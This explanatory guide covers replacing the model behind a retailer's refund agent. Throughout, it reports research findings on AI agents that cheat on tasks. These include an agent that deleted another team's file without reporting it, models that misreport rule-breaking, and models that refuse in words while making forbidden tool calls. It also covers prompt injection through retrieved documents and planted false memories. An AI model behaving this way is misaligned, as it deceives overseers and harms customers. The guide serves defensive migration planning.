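All the models that Kang and colleagues tested would have passed a check in which the operator loads the agent's rules onto the successor and asks whether it will follow them. Their promises all scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment, even without the persona and memory, and the averages were between 4.90 and 4.98.

A question that every model answers in the same way can't tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact. After the model promises to follow the rules,

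new odds that it is reliable = old odds × P(promise | reliable) / P(promise | unreliable)

If both kinds of model always promise, both probabilities are 1, so asking leaves the retailer's odds unchanged. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as what the policy requires in a particular case, might distinguish the models better, but they did not test one.

Asking the model afterwards is not much better. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during its tests. According to its Frontier AI Trends Report, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they reported the action accurately, they often called it permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The refund agent may likewise misread the policy and report that it complied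 after paying a refund the policy forbids. The retailer should compare the payment records with the policy instead.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A model can also refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It gave the models simulated tools from six fields, such as finance and medicine, and asked for data that the rules protected. Many requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The analysis covers 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests as a control. For each run, a program checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final reply refused the request.

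In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data-protection rules, while its tool calls queried patient data and exported a document. The researchers found such contradictions in all six models. Even with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that required the model to check that every action was authorised, about 5% of runs (219) combined a refusal with a forbidden call. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call.

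The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call under three versions of the system prompt.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

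The same safety paragraph improved GPT-5.2's result by 42 points and Claude's by 15. The instruction to use tools made five models less safe but DeepSeek safer. As in Kang and colleagues' persona result, the effect of a written instruction depended heavily on the model.

Claude leads the table at least partly because it often called no tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and a run without tool calls cannot include a forbidden one. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were safe, depending on the model. DeepSeek's unexpected improvement when the prompt encouraged tool use also came from calling fewer tools. The retailer's agent cannot do its job without tools, so the figures for runs with tool calls are more relevant to it. The retailer should also check that a successor with fewer violations still completes its tasks.

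Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data for all six models. The models did not attempt forbidden calls noticeably less often, although the study could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points. An operator should therefore not expect such a block to make the new model attempt fewer of them.

These models are several versions old, and the tests were deliberately hostile. The tools were simulated, and in most fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Some models may have made an exploratory call and then refused once they saw the data.

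Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the problem differently on five open-weight models. They wrote matching versions of each harmful request, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R 7B refused 67%, but Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused, compared with 10% for Command R. An operator who chose between the two by their chat refusals would have picked Qwen, the more dangerous agent.

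Part of the explanation lies inside the models. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, and in four of the five models it was weaker with tools than in chat. Unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. The wording of the prompts also differed between the chat and tool versions, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

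Neither study replaced the model in a working agent, but both affect how an operator should compare two models. A successor that refuses more fraudulent requests in conversation than the incumbent may still issue more fraudulent refunds, so the retailer has to compare the payment calls each model makes.

### Newer models can be safer or less safe

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published comparable cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

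OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Google's models differed widely, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, the highest rate.

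Google has also been redirecting requests for older models to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator that did nothing may now be running its agent on the model with the worst result in this test. Whether the agent became less safe depends on how often the old model cheated and whether the agent's work offers similar shortcuts. For instance, a refund agent might empty its queue by closing difficult cases without resolving them. The retailer could check its records for cases closed this way.

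Britain's AI Security Institute also measured cheating across successive OpenAI models, this time on cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, chance can produce a difference of about four points, so these figures show no clear change. However, Forkast, a minor news site, reports that the evaluation organisation METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested. The two organisations used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so a model can look unchanged in one test and worse in the other. Neither result is strong evidence of how an agent would handle refunds.

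A model's safety can also change while its alias stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Upgrading a model can weaken an agent's defences against prompt injection. Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, describes a customer of Promptfoo, a testing firm with a commercial interest in such findings, that moved its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. In Promptfoo's tests, the agent resisted 94% of injection attacks before the change and 71% after it, so the share of attacks that succeeded rose almost fivefold, from 6% to 29%. The attacks that got through were hidden in documents that the agent retrieved.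 The customer fixed the problem with a filter on the model's output, tighter control of its tools and a new system prompt. Zang does not say how many attacks the firm tried, and one customer's result with models from 2024 and 2025 doesn't show how often this happens today.

### Why behaviour changes and prompts need retuning

Much of a model's behaviour comes from fine-tuning, a later and cheaper stage of training. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress abilities the model already has, and providers repeat it for each release. A new model may therefore have all the knowledge of the old one but differ in when it refuses, how much it writes or when it calls a tool.

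One such habit is how literally the model follows instructions. Zang attributes the GPT-4.1 result to this habit, since a model that follows instructions more exactly may also follow those an attacker has hidden in a document. A more literal successor might apply the retailer's 30-day limit more reliably when a customer pleads for an exception, but it might also be more likely to approve a claim when white text hidden on the receipt instructs it to. Testing only with pleading customers would then make the upgrade look safer than it is.

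Default settings can also change. Google's Gemini models have adjustable filters for harmful content, and Zang reports that some newer models blocked nothing by default while others blocked content of medium risk and above. An operator that has never chosen a setting gets the new model's default, so it should set its choices in the configuration before the change.

The last cause is that the agent's prompts were tuned to the incumbent. Developers usually write a prompt by trying different wordings and keeping those that work. Suppose the retailer's team tried 30 versions of its refund instructions on the incumbent and kept the one with the highest score. Some of that score came from clear instructions, which should help any model. The rest came from a good fit with the incumbent's habits, and may be lost when the model changes. The successor starts at a disadvantage because the team hasn't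 tuned the instructions for it in the same way.

Yu and colleagues studied the errors that appear when a prompt is kept after its model is replaced. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify about 11,800 negative flips (cases the older model got right and the newer one got wrong) from the Gemini Flash family, then checked 50 by hand. With the direct prompt, the most common fault, at 31.3%, was that the newer model gave too much weight to a single detail. In another 13.9%, it applied the criteria too rigidly. With the question-based prompt, 33.3% of the failures came from an overly strict threshold for relevance. In 18.3%, the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These faults need different fixes, so a general instruction to be more careful is unlikely to fix them.

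The refund agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the old model was too generous, so the team added "NEVER refund after 30 days" at the top of the prompt. The returns policy further down makes an exception for parcels that arrive late. The old model balanced the two instructions fairly well, but a new model that reads them more literally refuses a customer whose parcel took five weeks to arrive. The team can fix this by stating the rule and its exception together, in plain words. The old model might become too generous again with that wording, so the team should keep each prompt with the model it was written for.

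The team should first run the new model with the old prompt, then rewrite the prompt and rerun all the tests, including the safety tests as well as the cases that prompted the rewrite. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, adding a few sentences that encouraged tool use cut GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs from 31% to 16%, so a rewrite that helps the agent finish more tasks could also make it break more rules.

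Many operators also use a language model to grade their agent's work, a job close to the one Yu and colleagues studied. If the retailer upgrades the agent and the grader in the same week, reported violations may fall only because the new grader is more lenient. The retailer should use the old grader to compare the two agents, then test the new grader separately on cases that people have already judged.

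## Does the agent's memory survive the change?

When an operator replaces the model, the agent's memory files usually stay in place, but the agent can still lose information. The successor may misread the incumbent's notes, the memory search may return the wrong entries, or the incumbent may never have written down a fact the successor needs. In all three cases the agent keeps running and no error appears. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tests for these problems.

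The writer is the model that turns the agent's experience into stored memory, and the reader is the model that uses that memory later. The embedder is a smaller model that converts a passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. To search the memory, the system converts the question into a vector and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. At the switch, the old model has written all of the stored memory, and the new model becomes its reader. The embedder can stay the same unless its provider retires it or the operator decides to upgrade it too.

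### Four memory formats

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a lamp arrived broken. The agent promises a $45 refund once it receives a photo, and the customer asks the retailer never to phone. The agent could store this conversation in four ways:

- Raw history keeps the whole conversation, and the reader goes through all of it every time.
- Retrieved chunks are short passages of the same conversation. The search returns only a few of them, so the reader may see the promise but miss the request about phoning.
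- Model-written notes are a summary, such as "Lamp broken, refund promised". The writer decides what to leave out, in this case the amount, the photo and the phone calls.
- Fixed-schema records have set fields, such as "refund promised: $45", "condition: photo" and "phone contact: no". Anything that has no field is lost.

A fifth option is to store memory in a model's weights, but that normally ties the memory to one model. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research design that keeps such memory usable after the model is replaced, although each new model needs its own trained adapter.

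### What happened when the reader changed

Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories, with 160 questions each, to test Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions covered plain facts, facts that changed, contradictions, and links between several facts. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training and a program could mark them exactly. Each model wrote notes and records for every history, then answered the questions using its own set and the other model's.

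The main measure is the performance a new reader B retains when it inherits the memory of an old writer A:

retained performance (A → B) = (accuracy of B with A's memory − chance) / (accuracy of B with its own memory − chance)

Chance, the accuracy that guessing would give, is practically zero here. Qwen answered 47.19% of questions correctly with its own notes and 33.91% with Llama's, so it retained 72% of its performance (0.3391/0.4719). Llama answered 37.62% correctly with its own notes and 47.53% with Qwen's, a retained performance of 126%.

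| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 |

Raw history and retrieved chunks don't require a model to write the memory. Llama scored 71% and Qwen scored 91% with raw history, compared with 53% and 56% with retrieved chunks.

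An operator who switches from Llama to Qwen would see accuracy fall by 3.7 points, from 37.6% to 33.9%. The 13.3-point loss is larger because it compares Llama's notes with notes Qwen would have written itself, which the operator doesn't have. Accuracy would stay at about 47% after a switch from Qwen to Llama.

Most of the difference came from which model wrote the notes. Qwen's notes scored about 47% whichever model read them, while Llama's scored between 34% and 38%. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space. Goyal and Ray estimate that 80% of the errors with notes arose when the model wrote them. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style did not help, because rewriting could not restore the missing facts. An agent upgraded to a much better model may therefore remember its customers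 no better than before.

The fixed-schema records did well partly because the researchers built the schema from the same event fields that generated the histories. A retailer would have to guess what its customers will say. With records, the reader also had a larger store and a different way to search it, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap between notes and records.

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each of which required an effect of more than five points. The two about vector indexes and repair succeeded. The other two were that notes would lose performance when the writer changed, averaged over both directions, and that notes would lose more than records. Both failed, with estimates of about −1.5 points, slightly opposite to the prediction, because the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other. These failures matter little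 to an operator, who migrates in only one direction. The results for each direction were not planned tests, but the differences are several times larger than their margins of error of about two points. However, the results come from one pair of small models and a scripted task, so the retailer cannot use them to predict whether its own migration will improve or reduce performance.

### The half-migrated index

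The researchers tested a change of embedder by moving from version 1.0 to version 1.5 of bge-large-en. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a database accepts a mixture without raising an error. But the two versions give the same passage different numbers, so the distance between an old vector and a new one doesn't reliably measure how similar two passages are in meaning.

| Index | Correct answers | Gain in points |
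|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 42.6% | – |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | +4.96 |
| All new vectors | 54.5% | +11.90 |

The half-migrated index lost 58% of the possible gain but still did better than the old one. A team tracking overall accuracy would see an improvement and might not notice that the agent now finds some older memories less reliably. The two embedders were closely related, and mixing unrelated ones could give worse results.

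Even with the fully migrated index, the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. The search was simple and returned eight passages, and a better one would probably have found more. With chunks, Goyal and Ray attribute 81% of the errors to the search. If the refund agent starts forgetting promises after a migration, the retailer should check what the search returned before concluding that the successor is at fault. It should also avoid changing the embedder and the model at the same time.

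### Repairing old memory

The researchers then tried to repair inherited memory until the new reader reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with memory built for it. Rewriting the notes without the original history failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the original history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76 each. Llama repaired none because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing. A higher limit might have changed this.

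Creating new vectors for the chunks and rebuilding the fixed-schema records both reached the target every time. The new vectors cost about $0.013 per history, and the rebuilt records cost almost nothing. At these prices, new vectors for 100,000 histories of the same size would cost $1,300. New notes would cost about $76,000 and might still not be good enough. If a company deletes its original conversations to save money or protect privacy, it can't rewrite its notes from them, and no other way of repairing notes worked at all.

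### Why another model's memory sometimes helps

Three other studies gave agents memory that a different model had written. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents general lessons from other kinds of programming task. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) had agents handle simulated bank customers and save a rule after each case. Both found that another model's memory helped. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave small models problem-solving advice extracted from a larger model's work, and found that the advice often did harm.

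| Study | Reader | No memory | Another model's memory | Its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, coding | GPT-5 mini | 51.5% | 51.8% or 52.8%, depending on the writer | 54.3% |
| Tablan and colleagues, banking | Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Tablan and colleagues, banking | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 39.7% |
| Chang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 50.6% | 60.0% |
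| Chang and colleagues, mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 27.4% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Goyal and Ray, notes | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Goyal and Ray, notes | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0% | 47.5% | 37.6% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how each study defines help. In the coding and banking studies, memory helps if the agent does better with it than with no memory. Another model's memory did better than the reading model's own in only two of the seven rows, and in both, the model that wrote the memory was the better model. The banking figures for a model's own memory are also too low for a fair comparison, because they include early attempts, when the store was nearly empty.

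Whether memory helps also depends on what it contains. A model can solve many mathematics problems without any memory, so advice can steer it away from a method that would have worked. Chang and colleagues suggest that the advice carried the larger model's habits and preferences, but they did not isolate that cause. On an easier mathematics test, Llama-3-8B's own memory also lowered its score, from 73.0% to 63.2%, so the way they extracted the advice may be part of the cause. No model, however, can work out a bank's rule on which card to offer. Tablan and colleagues had each rule specify when it applied and what to do, and used a program to check that it kept the important values exactly. Their company makes the memory system they tested, and the agents faced the same tasks that had produced the rules, so a retailer should expect a smaller benefit on new kinds of cases.

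Kim and colleagues found that general lessons transferred best and raw logs of commands worst. In one failure, an agent copied a command from a log, and the command crashed because the installed software no longer accepted one of its settings. The refund agent could make a similar mistake if its memory recorded how to call an old version of the payment service.

*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for models reading their own notes. Seven models wrote notes on questions that needed several facts, and each model read its own notes and those of every other model. On two sets of questions, models scored 13.7 and 25.9 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes. The same calculation on Goyal and Ray's notes gives only 1.7 points. Averaging over all pairs of models removes the effect of some models writing better notes, so these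 gaps measure how well a writer's notes suit a particular reader.

The larger gaps may come from the kind of notes the writers produced. Yang and colleagues told them to record evidence but not the answer, so some notes contained unfinished reasoning, such as a reminder to look up a film director's birth year. Each set had only 34 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models to tidy the notes and present them to suit each reader, the gap almost disappeared and average scores roughly doubled.

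Links to the original conversation can also make notes easier to transfer. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own topic pages, with each statement linked to a source that the model reading the page could open. Twelve combinations of writing and reading models scored between 90.1% and 93.3% on questions about long conversations. In a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, removing access to the sources cut accuracy from 89.0% to 80.3%. The tests covered answering questions rather than taking actions, and another model marked the answers, but the result supports keeping the original conversations for daily use as well as for repairs.

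### Lost restrictions

All these studies give every question or task about the same weight, but the refund agent's memories are not equally important. The agent can ask again if it forgets that a customer prefers store credit, but if it forgets that a customer reported a card stolen and told the retailer never to send money to it, the agent has no reason to ask and may pay a thief. The same goes for a withdrawn consent or a spending limit on one account. If 1,000 of the memory's 100,000 entries are restrictions, a migration could preserve 99% of the entries and still lose every restriction.

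The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from compaction, in which an agent replaces a long working context with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints, but extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

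*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found the loss in every model family it tested. It argues that a summariser shortens safety rules like any other text because nothing marks them as safety rules. *Governance Decay* (2026) also proposes keeping constraints out of the summary.

Asking the successor to condense the incumbent's notes does much the same thing to the whole memory at once. The retailer should therefore copy restrictions word for word and let the successor summarise only the rest.

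A summary can also turn somebody's claim into a permission. Suppose a customer forwards a message in which someone claims that a manager has waived the identity check. The agent condenses this to "identity check waived", and the successor later reads it as the retailer's decision. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error with seven ways of writing memories and seven models. The error occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in 17.8% of cases on average. The average rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a successor may distort new memories more often than the incumbent did, even with identical instructions. Some models' low rates overstate their reliability, because they avoided the error by not storing the claim at all.

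When Zhan and colleagues gave models memories that no longer showed their source, the models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. In an end-to-end test, the researchers labelled each memory to show whether the user had authorised it. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. But they chose the model for that test because it took the fewest unauthorised actions when memories were labelled, so a successor may follow the labels less reliably.

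### Planted instructions

An attacker can also plant a false memory that takes effect later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which a document causes an assistant to save an invented fact about its user, which influences the assistant when a relevant task comes up. The attacks caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save such memories, and defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently across models. In tests of up to 60 sessions, *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that entries planted in the memory system Letta took effect at a rate of around 15%, however many sessions had passed since the attack.

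A memory entry that never affected the old model may affect the new one. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, gave the same false sentence to five models that decided who could access a system. The sentence said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, when she had only the lowest level of access.

| Model | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
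| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40% |

If an operator had moved this agent from Claude Sonnet to Qwen, it would have wrongly granted two in five requests with the same memory. When the sentence stated without qualification that Alice was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. The scenarios were artificial and several of the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the experiment changed only the model that reads the memory, as a migration does.

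In one of Kwon's tests, the commercial memory products mem0 and LangMem rewrote every tentative claim as a plain fact. The current model's caution about uncertain claims doesn't help if its memory system has already removed the uncertainty. Labelling entries as unverified helped some models and had no effect on others. Letting the agent also check an official directory worked better, and none of the three models tested then wrongly granted a request.

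There is no direct evidence yet that a planted instruction passes from one model's memory to another. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested several pairs of OpenAI models with a shared memory, but a software bug caused the first model to save only the name of the planted rule. The second model often followed the rule anyway, probably because it found the attacker's original document in a shared collection. The paper draws no conclusion about transfer, and its authors have not repeated the test since fixing the bug. The result does show that deleting a bad memory may not be enough if the document it came from is still there.

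### How to move the memory

The retailer should first list everything the agent stores, including customer notes, saved lessons, vector indexes and summaries made by the harness. It should keep restrictions, consents and spending limits in fixed fields, separate from ordinary facts. A program can then compare the old and new memory field by field, so the team can check every restriction instead of a sample. Where possible, the payment gateway should enforce these restrictions, for example by refusing to pay a card reported stolen.

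Each entry must also record who made the statement, when, which model wrote the entry, and where the original message is. It should keep qualifiers such as "probably" and "the customer says". If nobody can trace an entry to a source, the agent may use it as background but not as grounds for a payment. For large refunds, the agent should also check the order database, because a false memory is much less dangerous when the payment doesn't depend on it alone. The team should also search for entries that read like instructions and remove the source documents of any it rejects.

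If the embedder is changing, the team should build a complete new index beside the old one and test it before switching. If the team has to migrate gradually, it should keep the old and new vectors apart and search each set with the embedder that made it.

The team should next test the exact pair of models in the direction of the move. It should put the same questions to the current model and the new model, both with the existing memory, and then to the new model with memory rebuilt from the original conversations. The first two results show what customers would notice, and the third shows whether rebuilding is worthwhile. Goyal and Ray found that the score on a quick test of 20 questions differed from the score on the other 140 by about 10 points on average. A quick test is therefore accurate enough to identify a disastrous migration, but the team shouldn't rely on it to approve a good one.

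Their method of tracing errors also works for a single failed question. The team first gives the successor the correct stored entry. If it now answers correctly, the search was at fault. If it still fails, the team gives it the original message. A correct answer at this point means the stored entry had lost or distorted the information. If the successor fails even with the original message, the problem is how it reads.

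Some of these tests should require the agent to act. In a copy of the system, a tester can request a refund to a blocked card or give the agent a reason to phone a customer who has refused calls. The team can also plant false permissions and hidden instructions in the copied memory and compare what the two models do. If the new model obeys an instruction that the old model ignores, that is a reason to stop the migration.

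Finally, the retailer should keep the original conversations, as far as its privacy obligations allow, at least until the successor has passed these tests. It should encrypt them, restrict access and set a deletion date. It should also try a few repairs in advance, because Llama's failures show that the original conversations are useless if the model cannot complete the repair. Rebuilding memory from old conversations can bring back details that a customer has since corrected or asked the retailer to delete, so the team must apply those changes again. Once the successor starts work, the retailer should mark which model wrote each entry, because the incumbent would have to read the successor's entries after a rollback.

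## What happens to unfinished work and to the outgoing agent?

The refund agent always has open cases, so the retailer has to replace the model while some are still in progress. Suppose 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily tasks have to wait for a photo, a returned parcel or an employee's decision, and the average wait is ten days. Then about 1,000 cases are waiting at any time (100 new cases a day × 10 days). For each one, the retailer has to decide which model will finish it and what information to give that model.

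### What a half-finished task holds

In one of these cases, a customer has returned a faulty $340 coffee machine. The refund exceeds the agent's $200 limit, so an employee has approved it. The case has seven parts, and most of them can go wrong if the retailer gives the successor only the conversation.

| Part | In this case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages between the customer and the agent | The successor reads it without the current rules |
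| Hidden reasoning | Why the agent believed the machine was faulty | The successor can't read it |
| Pending tool call | A payment request with no reply yet | The successor sends it again |
| Approval | An employee's consent to pay $340 | The successor applies it to another payment |
| Credentials | The agent's login to the payment service | The old agent can still pay |
| Timer | A reminder to write to the customer on Friday | The reminder goes out twice, or never |
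| Promise | "You'll have the money by Tuesday" | The successor overlooks it |

Google's *Interactions API* lets a harness continue a stored conversation by sending its identifier, but this restores only the messages and outputs. The harness has to send the tools and system instructions again each time. Otherwise, the successor would receive the customer's complaint without the returns policy. Google also deletes stored conversations after 55 days on its paid tier, so the retailer needs its own copy of any case that might stay open longer.

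### Who can read the old model's reasoning?

Many models reason before they answer. Providers return this reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with the next request so the model can build on it. The operator can't read it, and another model may not be able to either.

Anthropic calls these records thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can read blocks from Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5. An agent that switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore loses its earlier reasoning. The service leaves out the unreadable blocks without returning an error, so the request still succeeds. If the task later returns to Fable 5, that model can read the blocks again unless the harness has deleted them.

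On some newer models, Anthropic also ties each block to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. If the retailer rewrites its prompt for the successor and applies it to open conversations, requests can fail or lose their reasoning, even between models that could otherwise share it. Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that this restriction makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning to train rival models. The restriction applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5.

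Google's equivalent is the thought signature. Its *Thought signatures* warns that Gemini 3 models reject a request if a tool call in the current turn lacks one. For history that came from another model, Google provides a placeholder that skips the check but contains no reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers using the newer Interactions API resend the old model's thought blocks and Google handles compatibility. *Gemini thinking* does not promise that the new model will use those blocks. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) records that Google added a note in July 2026 on the limits of switching models within a conversation.

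The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. In an undated forum thread, *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a developer quotes an error message that a reasoning item can be sent only to the model that generated it. OpenAI may have changed this since. Changing accounts can also break a task, even when the model stays the same. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe how LiteLLM, a gateway that spreads requests over several accounts, sent follow-up requests to a different OpenAI organisation from the one that had encrypted the reasoning. The requests failed until LiteLLM deployed a fix.

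Losing the agent's reasoning can do noticeable harm, as Claude Code users found when a bug erased it. The safest plan is to assume the successor won't have it, so the agent should write its findings into the case record in plain text as it works, for example that the photo shows a cracked tank and the serial number matches the order.

### Three ways to switch

The retailer can let the outgoing agent finish its open cases, hand over each case at a suitable point, or switch immediately, whatever stage each case has reached.

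Letting old cases finish is called draining. The harness records which model each case started on, sends new cases to the successor, and keeps existing ones on the incumbent. When the incumbent has no cases left, the team shuts it down. Anthropic did something similar when it updated the agents behind Claude's Research feature, which could be at any point in a long search when new code arrived. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) calls the method rainbow deployment, in which old and new versions run side by side while traffic gradually moves to the new one.

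Software for long-running business processes has offered the same choice for years. In Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, pinned workflows finish on the version they started on, while auto-upgrade workflows move to new code as the operator releases it. According to Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection*, an old version is "draining" while it has open pinned workflows and "drained" once they have all closed. Microsoft offers a similar feature in Durable Functions. Both companies' tools fix only the program's version, so a pinned program that calls its model through an alias can still change models halfway through a case.

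Draining is the least disruptive method, but it takes time. Claude Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027, so if the longest refund case takes 30 days, an agent on that model should take its last new case by 23 December 2026, or earlier if the team wants a margin. Draining also leaves the old model's faults in place. If the retailer is switching because that model obeys instructions hidden in receipts, it won't want the model to handle another 1,000 cases.

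For processes that run for weeks or years, Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* recommends changing versions at a checkpoint, where the process ends one run and starts another from its saved state. In the refund agent, a good checkpoint is a moment when every tool has replied and the agent is waiting for the customer. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, set out a handover in six steps:

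1. Stop giving the old agent work, let it finish or cancel its current step, and lock it out.
2. Save its memory, pending work and software version.
3. Check that the saved state is complete and that the new setup has the necessary tools.
4. Connect the new setup to its own accounts and credentials.
5. Load the saved state and open fresh sessions.
6. Verify the result, settle any action whose outcome is unclear, and resume.

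The old agent stays locked out even if it reconnects later. In a supervised trial, Zhao and Zhao moved tasks from the agent system Codex to another, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. When they deliberately interrupted a sixth task, the system recovered, rejected a late reply from the interrupted attempt and recorded the task as complete only once. The trial shows that the mechanism can work, but it was too small to show how often the mechanism fails. It also did not test whether the two systems behaved alike.

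Switching immediately is sometimes the only option, as when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. The successor then has to work out which actions the old model had started, and continue a line of work it might not have chosen.

### How well do models continue each other's work?

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models in the middle of 500 programming tasks. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company, either Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the stronger model took over, averaged over seven switching points.

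| What the stronger model received | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The original task, with no earlier work | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Edited files and the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Edited files and the weaker model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| No handover: the weaker model worked alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |

When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it did best if it started again and worst if it inherited the full history. For Claude, starting again was also cheaper, at $0.90 per task including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the history. The history helped when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. After taking over from Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 81.0% of tasks with the history and 75.4% without it.

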